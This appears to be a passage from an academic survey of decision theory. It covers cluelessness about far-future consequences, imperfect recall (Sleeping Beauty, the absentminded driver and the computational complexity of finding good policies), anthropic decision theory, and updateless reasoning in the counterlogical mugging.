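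Their example is a model that predicts how many miles a car will last. It should include the make and design of the car, but adding the driver's weight would probably make it worse. Suppose that being one standard deviation heavier than average takes 1,000 miles off a car's life. A model that leaves weight out is biased, which adds 1,000², or 1 million, to its average squared error. A model that includes weight has to estimate the size of the effect from data. If it has data on only a few cars and its estimate is typically wrong by 3,000 miles, including weight adds 3,000², or 9 million. The model should then leave weight out, even though weight matters. With more than nine times as many cars, the typical error would fall below 1,000 miles, and the model should include weight.

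Thorstad and Mogensen list several reasons to expect models of the far future to be like the model with too few cars. Models of the far future need many variables and assumptions that no data support, such as a formula linking the speed of space travel to the number of future people. Some of their inputs are guesses that may themselves be biased. Statisticians usually control bias and variance by testing a model on new observations, but they can't do that here because nobody has observed the long-run effects of an act such as getting up early.

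### Is the answer circular?

That last difficulty also counts against Thorstad and Mogensen's answer. We know that leaving out the driver's weight improves the car model because we can compare the size of the effect with the size of the error, or test both models on new cars. We can't do either for the far future. A model that ignores far-future effects ranks two acts as it would if those effects were equal, an assumption Thorstad and Mogensen rejected as a remarkable coincidence. A false assumption can still be the best one available, as it is in the car example, but an agent needs some reason to think so.

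DiGiovanni (2026) makes a similar objection in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*. If a heuristic favours an act, we can infer nothing about the act's total consequences unless we have reason to believe that the heuristic tracks them. The same objection applies to the argument from effort. An agent that stops thinking because more thought would not improve its decision enough must have some idea of what counts as an improvement, and on the first premise most of any improvement lies in the far future.

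Thorstad and Mogensen argue that procedural rationality differs from substantive rationality. They imagine Frank, who buys certain shares because mysterious voices told him to. Those shares happen to maximise his expected utility, so he makes the right choice by an irrational procedure. They also borrow a case from Derek Parfit in which an armed robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe. If you could make yourself temporarily insane, threats would no longer work on you, so it would be rational to adopt an irrational way of deciding.

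These cases show that a rational procedure is not simply one that produces the right act, or one that it would be right to adopt, but they do not show that we can rank procedures without knowing how well their results compare. Thorstad and Mogensen also appeal to how clear the verdicts in their three cases seem, but someone who accepts the first premise may wonder whether the verdicts seem clear only because we are used to ignoring the far future.

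This answer deals better with the worry that too much is demanded of agents than with the worry that they will be unable to choose. If no amount of thought would reveal the far-future effects of getting up early, an agent can reasonably skip trying to work them out, however important they are. But skipping the calculation doesn't give the agent a reason to choose one act over another. If it then goes by the short-run effects, it needs some reason to treat those as decisive.

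### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

Kollin and colleagues try to supply that reason by changing what the agent ought to aim at. In their theory, called bracketing, an agent making a single decision sets aside, or brackets out, the beneficiaries for whom it is clueless about which option is better. The theory is unrelated to the choice bracketing that economists study, in which people make decisions separately.

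They illustrate it with Mogensen's example of a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In their simplified version, the donation affects one child at risk of malaria, one sick child, and future people, whose welfare depends on whether resources run out.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they do not |
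|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If you give to Make-A-Wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent, so the expected total is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If you give to Against Malaria, the population may grow, and the chances in your credal set range from 30 to 80 per cent. The expected total then ranges from 15 down to −60, so you cannot say which donation is better. But you are clueless only about the future people, and if you leave them out, Against Malaria is better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for Make-A-Wish.

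The simplest version of the theory asks about each person separately and ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear. Kollin and colleagues call this bottom-up bracketing, and they reject it because of cases like the following, in which you have no idea how likely some event is:

| Option | Ann, Bob and Cara get, if the event happens | Ann, Bob and Cara get, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
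| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

You cannot tell which option is better for Bob or for Cara, so under bottom-up bracketing you consider only Ann and choose A, which is better for her. But B gives the three people a total of 20 whatever happens, compared with 11 under A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, in which you look for the largest groups whose total you can compare and choose what is better for them. Here that group is all three people, so you choose B, and in the donation case it is the two children.

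Top-down bracketing can still rank options in a circle. Suppose again that you know nothing about the chance of the event:

| Option | Ann and Bob get, if the event happens | Ann and Bob get, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

When you compare A and B, you are clueless about Bob and about the total, so you decide based on Ann and choose A. For the same reason, you choose B over C. But C has a higher total than A whatever happens, so you choose C over A.

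Agents with circular preferences can give up value and get nothing in return. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. You have A, and you can either swap it now for a slightly worse version or keep it and later be offered a swap for B, then one for C. If you keep A and turn down B, you will end up with C. You prefer B to C, so you would take B. But you prefer even the worse version of A to B, so you swap now, although you could have kept A.

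Kollin and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole plans. They first remove any plan that requires a choice with a lower expected total on every function in the credal set, and they use bracketing only to choose among the rest. This rules out both versions of A in the example, because C is better than either whatever happens. Ann then favours B over C. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that this is the right extension of their theory, since it may not require an agent to gather information that would change whom the agent brackets out.

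It is also hard to decide what to bracket. If the units are people, the theory may not determine what you should do. A donation changes who will be born, so it seems to be good for some far-future people and bad for others, and the largest groups for which you can compare the options may then be better off under different ones. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. You have no idea whether a given region will contain happier people if you donate, so you can bracket it out. But people are what matter morally, and it would be odd if dividing the world into regions changed their claim on us.

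Brian Hedden has objected to the kind of principle bracketing relies on. He argues that if you cannot say which option is better for Bob, Bob's interests are not evenly balanced, so a small benefit to Ann need not settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because on their view Bob's interests give you no reason either way. Their main argument is that bracketing gives the intuitively right answer in cases like the donation. Bracketing is therefore a precise statement of the common-sense view that we may ignore what we cannot assess, but someone who doubts that view will want a further argument.

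### Consequences nobody has thought of

Bracketing favours present beneficiaries only if we are clueless about the far future and not about the near future. In 2021 Greaves and William MacAskill defended longtermism, roughly the view that the far-future effects of our acts matter most. They doubted that any plausible imprecision in our credences would undermine it. For instance, they did not think that a reasonable credal set would contain any function on which work to reduce risks from AI saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Longtermists also point to "lock-in" events, such as human extinction, after which the future would be much easier to predict.

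Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident. We may know that extinction would be bad without knowing which acts make it less likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. They also stress unawareness, the fact that some possible consequences have never occurred to us. An agent can add a catch-all possibility for everything it has not thought of, but it has no principled way to decide how probable that possibility is or how good or bad it would be.

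DiGiovanni builds a more general argument on unawareness. Impartial concern for everyone justifies preferring one act to another only if you expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would find it better. DiGiovanni argues that no one understands the consequences across the whole cosmos in enough detail to say what this idealised self would conclude, so impartial concern never justifies preferring one act to another.

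According to DiGiovanni, MacAskill objects that if we don't know whether the consequences we are unaware of are good or bad, we should treat them as cancelling out. DiGiovanni replies that learning of one new consequence should change our beliefs about the others, so we have no reason to expect an exact balance. A reader answered that if we know which way to change our beliefs, we should do so and act on the result. But DiGiovanni claims that the evidence points in several directions and its net effect is unclear. They disagree about whether an effect of unknown direction should get an expected value of zero, which would let the agent act on what it does know, or a range of values on both sides of zero, which usually wouldn't.

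Others argue that in ordinary life, bounded agents always have incomplete models and overlook things, yet are not clueless about everything. DiGiovanni accepts this but holds that they are clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 essay, objects that it is unclear which comparisons do. It also seems possible that agents are not clueless about every choice concerning the far future.

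Someone might ignore the argument because, if it is right, nothing they do matters. DiGiovanni answers that it undermines only impartial concern for total consequences. Honesty and compassion would still matter, so a person who carried on as before might be neglecting them to pursue a goal that can't guide their choices.

That essay was one of 76 entries in a competition to criticise DiGiovanni's argument. Selected entries appeared during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026. Aldred (2026, *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*) reports that the judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, did not award the prize of up to $50,000 reserved for any entry that transformed the debate.

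The winning essay argued that even an agent with very imprecise beliefs can rule out many acts. Suppose you can have a sure 40, a bet that pays 100 if some claim is true, or a bet that pays 100 if it is false, and you have no idea how likely the claim is. Neither bet is better than the sure 40 on every probability function. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, your expected payoff is 50 on every function, so you should not take the 40. The essay proposed choosing an act that is the single best option on at least one function. One judge thought this was very weak support, because such an act may look terrible on the other functions.

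*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding 2026), which shared second place, criticises maximality for changing its verdicts abruptly. In the donation example, maximality requires you to choose Against Malaria as long as no function puts the chance of resources running out above 36 per cent. If a single function puts it at 37 per cent, both donations become permissible. Vinding prefers rules whose verdicts change gradually. One suggestion is to divide the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value by half the combined width of those ranges. If the top of the range for resources running out is 37 per cent, the score is about 0.71 in favour of Against Malaria. At 42 per cent it is zero, and at 80 per cent it is 0.76 in favour of Make-A-Wish. One judge objected that the boundaries of our credal sets are hopelessly fuzzy. A donor who is unsure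 whether the top of the range should be 40 or 80 per cent won't know which charity the score favours.

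## How should an agent act when it cannot tell which of its situations it is in?

Some agents, unlike clueless ones, know exactly what each act leads to in each situation but cannot tell which situation they are in. Game theorists study this problem as imperfect recall, which means forgetting something one once knew. In the extreme case, called absentmindedness, an agent does not know whether it has faced the same choice before.

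Poor memory is only one reason an agent might be unable to tell which situation it is in. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, note that a driver may picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth. A similar problem arises for an organisation that has to give all its staff the same simple instructions, and for a computer program that runs in many places at once if no copy has access to the others' inputs.

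### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga popularized the best-known puzzle of this kind, the Sleeping Beauty problem, in a 2000 paper. On Sunday, researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, that is the only time they wake her. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. What probability should she give to heads?

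"Halfers" say ½, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up however the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking up. "Thirders" say ⅓, because she could be in any of three awakenings that feel the same to her (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails). If the researchers repeat the experiment 1,000 times, the coin lands heads in about 500 runs, which produce about 500 awakenings, and tails in the rest, which produce about 1,000. So only about a third of the awakenings follow heads. SIA, described earlier, gives the thirder answer. SSA gives the halfer answer if the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings.

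If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, a thirder raises her probability for heads from ⅓ to ½. A halfer who updates in the usual way raises hers from ½ to ⅔, which seems odd for a fair coin. "Double halfers" avoid this by staying at ½, but then they don't update in the usual way.

We could try to find out who is right by asking how Beauty should bet on the coin. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) imagines that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants to maximize her total profit. If she buys at £x every time she wakes, she makes £2(1 − x) after tails and loses £x after heads. Her expected profit is £(1 − 1.5x), so on Sunday she would want her later selves to buy at any price below about 67p.

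What she actually does when she wakes depends on her probabilities and also on her decision theory. Causal decision theory tells her to choose by what her act would cause, and buying a coupon now does not cause her to buy one on the other day. Evidential decision theory tells her to choose by what her act would be evidence for, and buying now is excellent evidence that she buys on the other day too. The most she would pay is:

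| Probability of heads | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 50p | 67p |
| ⅓ | 67p | 80p |

Two of the four combinations match the Sunday policy. The causal thirder matches it by giving tails a higher probability, and the evidential halfer by counting two purchases if the coin landed tails. The evidential thirder does both, which counts the second awakening twice, so at a price of 75p she would buy and lose an average of 12.5p per run. The causal halfer does neither, so at 60p she would refuse, although buying would earn her an average of 10p per run.

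Armstrong concludes that we cannot infer Beauty's probabilities or her decision theory from her bets. Her bets do suggest that certain beliefs fit with certain decision theories.

### The absentminded driver

An agent's choices can also affect how often it faces the same choice, whereas Beauty's don't affect how often she wakes. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home on the motorway. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

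He gets 1 if he decides to continue at every exit and 0 if he decides to leave at every exit. He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit.

| Where he ends up | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 1 − p | 0 |
| Home | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Motel | p² | 1 |

The expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². Tossing a coin at each exit gives him 1.25. The best policy gives him 4/3, at p = ⅔, where the slope, 4 − 6p, is zero. In 1957 J. R. Isbell showed that randomising like this can beat every fixed choice only if the agent is absentminded.

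Suppose the driver adopts this policy and reaches an exit. In nine typical trips he would reach the first exit nine times and the second six times, so a thirder puts the probability that this is the first exit at 9/15, or ⅗. Piccione and Rubinstein then let him choose p again. If he is at the first exit, a policy of p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Weighting these by ⅗ and ⅖ gives an expected payoff that peaks at 1.8 when p = ⅓, compared with 1.6 at p = ⅔. The driver therefore wants to abandon his policy as soon as he reaches an exit, even though he always knew he would reach one and his preferences have not changed. If he had chosen p = ⅓ in the bar, his expected payoff would have been only 1.

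Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. The calculation contains the same mistake that the Beauty who pays 80p makes. It applies the new probability p at both exits, and then counts the second exit again as a place where the driver might now be.

The inconsistency disappears if the driver assumes that he controls only what he does at this exit and that he will follow his policy at any other:

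| Choice now | Value if this is the first exit (probability ⅗) | Value if this is the second exit (probability ⅖) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Continuing past the first exit is worth 2 because at the second his policy gives him 4 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time. Leaving and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his policy. Any other policy would give him a reason to depart from it. If he planned to continue every time, he would think he was equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving now would be worth 2 compared with 1 for continuing. If he planned to leave every time, he would know this was the first exit and that continuing just once would get him home.

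The driver expects 8/5 at an exit but only 4/3 in the bar because good trips take him to more exits than bad ones. In nine typical trips, he ends up in the disastrous area three times, at home twice and at the motel four times, for a total of 12, or 4/3 per trip. The six trips that avoid the disastrous area each take him to two exits, and the other three take him to only one. If he wrote down the trip's eventual payoff at every exit, his 15 notes would add up to 24, or 8/5 per exit.

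Because of this difference, a bet can be bad before a trip and good during it. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a traveller has an even chance of leaving the road at each of two junctions and can't tell them apart. A $30 ticket pays $100 if he passes both. Before the trip he has a one in four chance of winning, so a single ticket is worth $25 and he should refuse it. But if someone offers him a ticket at each junction he reaches, he should buy. Half the time he buys one losing ticket, a quarter of the time two losing tickets, and a quarter of the time two winning ones, for an average profit of $5.

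The agreement between planning and acting depends on the agent's situations falling into separate groups, so that if the driver at one exit thinks it might be another, the driver at that other exit also thinks it might be the first. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the best policy to choose at the bar is no longer the best thing to do on the road.

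### Three standards for a policy

The driver's policy is ex ante optimal, meaning it has the highest expected payoff when judged before the situation begins. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares this standard with two for judging a policy from inside the situation.

One of them combines causal decision theory with thirding, as in the driver's calculation above. A policy is causally stable if an agent reasoning this way never expects to gain by departing from it just once. The other combines evidential decision theory with double halving. A policy is evidentially stable if an agent reasoning this way never expects to gain by changing what it does in one kind of situation, assuming it makes the same change whenever that situation arises. To work this out, the agent gives each complete course of events the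 probability it had at the start, rules out any in which the situation never arises, and ignores how often the situation arises in the rest.

The driver reaches an exit on every trip, so reaching one rules nothing out. An evidential double halfer at an exit therefore gives each destination the same probability as he did in the bar, and again chooses p to maximise 4p − 3p². He would put the probability that this is the first exit at ⅔ instead of ⅗, but his best policy is still p = ⅔.

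The three standards give the same answer for the driver, but not in every problem. Every ex ante optimal policy is evidentially stable, and every evidentially stable policy is causally stable, but neither converse holds in general.

A causally stable policy can be bad. Suppose the driver's home is now at the third exit and is worth 6, and everywhere else is worth 0. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of example. If the driver plans to leave at every exit, he knows that he is at the first one. Continuing once would take him to the second, where he would leave and get nothing. A causal reasoner therefore has no reason to change this policy, although it is worth 0. An evidential reasoner would notice that continuing with probability ⅔ at every exit is worth 6 × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓, or about 0.89.

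Evidential stability has a similar weakness when an agent faces more than one kind of situation. Suppose you put a key in one of two drawers, forget which, and later look in only one of them. Finding it in the right-hand drawer is worth 2, finding it in the left-hand drawer 1, and not finding it 0. If your policy is to use the left-hand drawer both times, you can't gain by changing only where you put the key or only where you look, so the policy is stable even though it gets you 1 instead of 2. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the 2 could be any larger number, so a stable policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

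### Why the best policy is hard to find

The driver's expected value, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial, a sum of terms in which variables are multiplied together. The expected value of any policy in a finite problem of this kind is also a polynomial. It is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, and that probability is the product of the probabilities of all the choices and chance events leading to the outcome. If the agent faces the same situation twice on the way, the same probability appears twice in the product, which is where the p² comes from.

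The conversion also works in reverse. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, show how to turn the problem of maximising a polynomial, such as 2x²y − 3xyz with each variable between 0 and 1, into a decision problem. A coin toss picks one of the two terms. For 2x²y, the agent chooses between left and right twice for x and once for y, and gets 4 if it goes left every time. For −3xyz, it chooses once for each variable, and gets −6 if it goes left every time. Otherwise it gets 0. If x, y and z are its probabilities of going left at the corresponding choices, its expected utility is ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz, which is the original polynomial. A general method for finding the best policy under imperfect recall would therefore also maximise any such polynomial, which is known to be hard.

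Forgetting can make a trivial task hard. Take any 3-SAT problem, as described earlier, where every condition has the form "this or that or the other". A random draw picks one condition. The agent then calls each of the condition's three statements true or false, one at a time, and earns 1 if its answers satisfy the condition. Each time, it knows only which statement it is judging, and has forgotten the condition and its earlier answers. If the agent could remember the condition, one correct answer would always be enough to satisfy it. Without that memory, the agent needs a fixed answer for every statement, and can be sure of earning 1 only if those answers satisfy every condition at once.

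Finding an ex ante optimal policy is therefore NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every problem unless P = NP. An agent with perfect recall can find one in polynomial time. Finding a near-optimal policy is also hard. If utilities run from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best policy reaches some target or misses it by a given margin, for any margin below ⅛. In the 3-SAT task, an agent that answers by tossing a coin earns ⅞ on average if each condition has three different statements. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee noticeably more on every problem that has a perfect answer.

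Tewolde and colleagues (2023) also prove that approximating the best policy is hard even when the agent faces only one kind of situation, at most twice. With only one kind of situation, every evidentially stable policy is ex ante optimal, so finding one is just as hard. An agent that uses evidential reasoning therefore can't count on finding a policy it would be content with.

Causally stable policies are easier to find because the agent can search for them by making small changes that raise its expected payoff. If the driver slightly raises his probability of continuing at every exit, the effect on his expected payoff, per unit of probability added, is the value of continuing at each exit, weighted by the chance that he gets there and summed. With p = ⅔, this is 1 × 2 + ⅔ × 1 = 8/3. The effect of raising his probability of leaving is 1 × 0 + ⅔ × 4, which is also 8/3, so shifting a little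 probability from one to the other gains nothing. Dividing 8/3 by the expected number of exits he reaches, 5/3, gives the 8/5 that the causal thirder calculated. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this relationship always holds, and that the causally stable policies are exactly those at which no small change brings an improvement in proportion to its size.

This puts the search for a causally stable policy in the class CLS (continuous local search). Problems in this class always have a solution, which an algorithm can find by following a smooth slope until it levels off, but this may take exponentially many steps. Finding a causally stable policy to a high precision is CLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Computer scientists think that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these problems in general, but that they are easier than NP-hard ones. The 2023 proof that the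 problem belongs to CLS covered only cases where it is easy to calculate a lower limit on how often the agent reaches each situation. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues removed this restriction by measuring each departure from the policy by its effect on ex ante utility.

The 2024 paper also shows that the precision the agent needs matters a great deal. Suppose the agent wants to get within one part in 1,000 of stability. "Coarse" precision allows the time it takes to grow as a power of 1,000, while "fine" precision allows it to grow only as a power of the number of digits in 1,000, which is a much stricter limit.

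| What the agent is looking for | Coarse precision | Fine precision |
|---|---|---|
| An ex ante optimal policy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| An evidentially stable policy | Polynomial time if each situation has a fixed number of options, but probably not otherwise | PLS-complete if each situation has a fixed number of options |
| A causally stable policy | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

Polynomial local search (PLS) is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve by making one discrete improvement after another. It contains CLS and probably includes harder problems. An agent looking for an evidentially stable policy can improve its behaviour in one situation at a time, but even finding the best change for one situation is hard when there are many options. Checking a policy is also easier under causal reasoning, because the agent only has to consider switching to each available option,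 while an evidential reasoner has to compare every possible mixture of options.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal reasoning does give such an agent a policy it can find and recognise. But causally stable policies are easier to find partly because the standard is weaker, and the driver who always leaves at the first exit meets it while getting nothing. Russell and Subramanian proposed judging an agent by how well its program does, and stability alone does not guarantee that it does well.

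### How well local search works in practice

These results concern the worst case. To study more typical problems, Tewolde and colleagues published a set of 61 generated benchmark problems in February 2026. The problems are of three types. The first models testing an agent in simulation before deploying it. Such a test is informative only if the agent can't tell it from deployment, so the agent needs a single policy for both. The second involves searching for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, while forgetting the unsuitable ones to protect their privacy. It resembles a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss. The third consists of random decision trees.

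The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, with several methods that only look for causally stable policies. Plain gradient descent (here, ascent) repeatedly steps in the steepest uphill direction. Someone has to choose the step size, since large steps may overshoot and small ones take a long time. AMSGrad is a version that adapts its step sizes as it runs.

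Regret matching needs no step size. For each option, the agent keeps a running total of how much better that option would have done than its current policy. It then chooses among the options with positive totals, each with a probability proportional to its total. A variant called RM+ also resets negative totals to zero. If the driver uses RM+ and starts with a 0.5 probability of continuing, that probability jumps to 1, falls to 0.2, rises to about 0.66, and then approaches ⅔.

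| Method | Problems on which it converged (of 61) | Problems on which it found the best value of any method, or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| RM+ | 55 | 43 |

Each method had four hours per problem, or twelve for the three largest candidate searches. Gurobi never finished on a simulation problem with more than about 100,000 nodes in its decision tree, or on any other problem with more than about 20,000. The largest problems had millions of nodes. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and RM+ took seven minutes, and both reached the same value.

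RM+ clearly beat plain gradient descent. Its advantage over AMSGrad is less clear, because it found the best value more often but converged less often. RM+ has nothing to adjust, whereas the researchers tried four step sizes for gradient descent and 27 combinations of settings for AMSGrad on every problem and reported the best, which favoured the gradient methods.

On every simulation and candidate-search problem that Gurobi finished, gradient descent and RM+ found policies as good as Gurobi's, usually in a tiny fraction of the time. They did less well on random trees. On one of the smallest, Gurobi took 25 minutes to find the best value, 0.53, while RM+ stopped at 0.50 in under a second. For the largest problems, nobody knows how far the policies fall short, because no method found the optimum.

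Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which all the local methods do terribly. In one, the agent chooses x between 0 and 1 to maximise (x¹⁰⁰ − 0.01)² ÷ 0.01. The value is about 98 at x = 1 and only 0.01 at x = 0, but moving uphill from about 95 per cent of starting points leads to x = 0. The benchmarks suggest that such traps are uncommon in problems with a natural structure, but an agent stuck in one would have no sign of it, because its policy would be causally stable.

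### Deciding without settling the probabilities

None of this determines whether Beauty should assign heads a probability of ½ or ⅓, but Armstrong argues that she can decide what to do without an answer. He says the usual ways of giving a probability its meaning do not work here. Long-run frequencies support ⅓ if we count awakenings and ½ if we count experiments, and betting arguments depend on how much each awakened Beauty cares about the others. His anthropic decision theory uses only what everyone agrees on: the coin's ordinary probability, Beauty's values, and the fact that her copies will decide alike.

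In the standard puzzle, Beauty can work out on Sunday what she wants her later selves to do and commit them to it. In another version there is no Sunday, and the researchers simply create one person after heads or two identical people after tails. Armstrong argues that how a problem arose should make no difference, so these people should act as a common ancestor would have wanted. What they should pay for the coupon then depends on what they value:

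| What Beauty cares about | The most she should pay |
|---|---|
| The total money raised for some cause | 67p |
| The total welfare of all her copies | 67p |
| The average welfare of her copies | 50p |
| Only herself, identified by her body | 67p |
| Only herself, identified by her psychology | 50p |

If she cares about the average gain, two copies who each gain 1 − x count the same as one, so her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive only if x is below 50p. The most she should pay rises if the average includes other people, to about 57p with one other person and about 65p with ten. This mirrors a problem with SSA, whose probabilities change with the choice of reference class. Armstrong suggests that the reference class corresponds to the people an agent cares about.

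The two kinds of selfishness differ in how they count losses after heads, when only one of two possible people exists. An agent who identifies with her body doesn't mind losing the bet in a world where the other person exists instead, so she gives her losses half the weight they have for an agent who regards whoever exists in that world as herself. Both agents ignore what the other person wins after tails. As a result, the first would pay up to 67p for the bet and the second up to 50p. Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept in such cases, and that agents who could change their definition of it would want to.

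The theory also covers agents who are not identical. They can adopt a belief about how their decisions are connected, provided that holding the belief makes it true. For example, suppose the two Beauties support the same cause, but each has a 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon 5p more because she likes its colour. If both believe that they will make the same choice whenever the price is below 67p or above 72p, they will. Armstrong also applies the theory to the doomsday argument, and concludes that the argument gives us no reason to fear extinction more than ordinary probabilities do.

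A causal decision theorist can object that this assumes what it needs to prove. If my choice doesn't affect what my copy does, I still need a reason to choose as though it settled both. Armstrong answers that any agent, including a causal one, would want its future copies to reason this way, and that selfish agents can see the principle as a deal from which they all gain. That is a good reason to make the deal beforehand, but it is less convincing to someone who has just woken up, never made such a deal, and cannot influence whether anyone else keeps it. Armstrong claims only that following his theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory. He also accepts that agents who differ need an agreed way to divide those gains, which the theory does not provide.

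Another criticism is that the theory doesn't cover what an agent should believe. This came up in a discussion of updateless decision theory, and Armstrong calls his own theory the anthropic version of that theory. A forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why the driver shouldn't just recompute the best policy at each exit and follow it. A commenter agrees that this gives the right decision but finds it "epistemically" unsatisfying, because the driver never uses the probability that he is at the first exit. Armstrong would reply that no such probability is fundamental. That is easier to accept when the agent only has to bet than when it wants to know what it is about to see.

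Avoiding the dispute about probability doesn't save the agent any computation either. Under Armstrong's theory, copies that share a goal should follow the policy that is best ex ante. Finding that policy takes one line of algebra in Beauty's case, but in general it is the NP-hard problem described above, and an agent with limited computing power would have to use local search. To work out which changes to its policy are improvements, it would weight each situation it might be in by how often its policy leads there. Those are the thirder's weights, so the agent would be calculating with them even if it took no position on the probability of heads.

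## Should an agent fix its policy before it has thought the matter through?

The absentminded driver never learns anything on the road that makes his policy look wrong, but other agents may discover, sometimes just by thinking, that the policy they would have chosen at the start is about to lose them money. They can still be better off being the kind of agent that sticks to it.

### When a free calculation does harm

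Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) describes a puzzle called the counterlogical mugging, adapted from a version with a coin toss. Someone who can predict your decisions looks up a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, he will give you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid him $100 if it had been even. If it is even, he will ask you for the $100. He explains these rules, tells you that the digit is even, and asks for the $100.

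An agent that has not worked out whether the digit is odd or even gives each a probability of ½. A policy of paying is then worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows the digit is even, paying only loses $100. An agent that always acts on its latest beliefs will refuse. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent will never collect the $10,000 when a digit is odd. Over 1,000 such offers with different digits, it would make nothing, while an agent that always paid would make about $4.95 million.

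In Russell and Wefald's theory, an agent can lose only time and effort by doing a calculation. Here it can lose more, because someone else's behaviour depends on how the agent would respond to the result.

An updateless agent avoids this loss. It picks the policy that looks best according to its prior (the beliefs it started with) and follows that policy whatever it observes. The policy can still respond to observations, such as by having the agent take an umbrella if rain is forecast. But the agent judges the policy by how well it does across all the situations the prior allows, including those the agent now knows it is not in. Logical updatelessness extends this to facts learned by calculation, so the agent also uses the beliefs about mathematics that it held before calculating.

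*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes two versions of updateless decision theory. UDT 1.0 chooses the best response to one observation at a time, and UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once. The difference matters if, for example, you have to press a red or green button twice, and someone wipes your memory in between but tells you which press is which. You win $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.0 will press red if it expects to press red on the other turn. An agent using UDT 1.1 presses green both times because it chooses the two presses together.

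Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if its results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. An agent that acts on its latest beliefs has no such guarantee. A 2012 forum post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, describes a program too weak to calculate the digit, which must write a stronger program to face the predictor in its place. The weak program only has to decide whether the stronger one will pay, which amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It should take the bet, so the stronger program will pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

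The stronger program does not have to avoid arithmetic, however. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 follow-up, suggests that it should pay the predictor but still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

### What would you have done if the digit were different?

Unlike a coin flip, a digit of pi could not have come out differently. To find out what you would have done if it had, Nesov's predictor edits your program, replacing the step that computes the digit with the opposite answer, and checks whether the edited program pays. Wei Dai objected in the comments that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, or if a digit of pi were different, so the result depends on how the predictor's program happens to work. He accepted that there is an answer to what you would do if someone *told* you the digit was even, because the predictor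 can run your program with that message.

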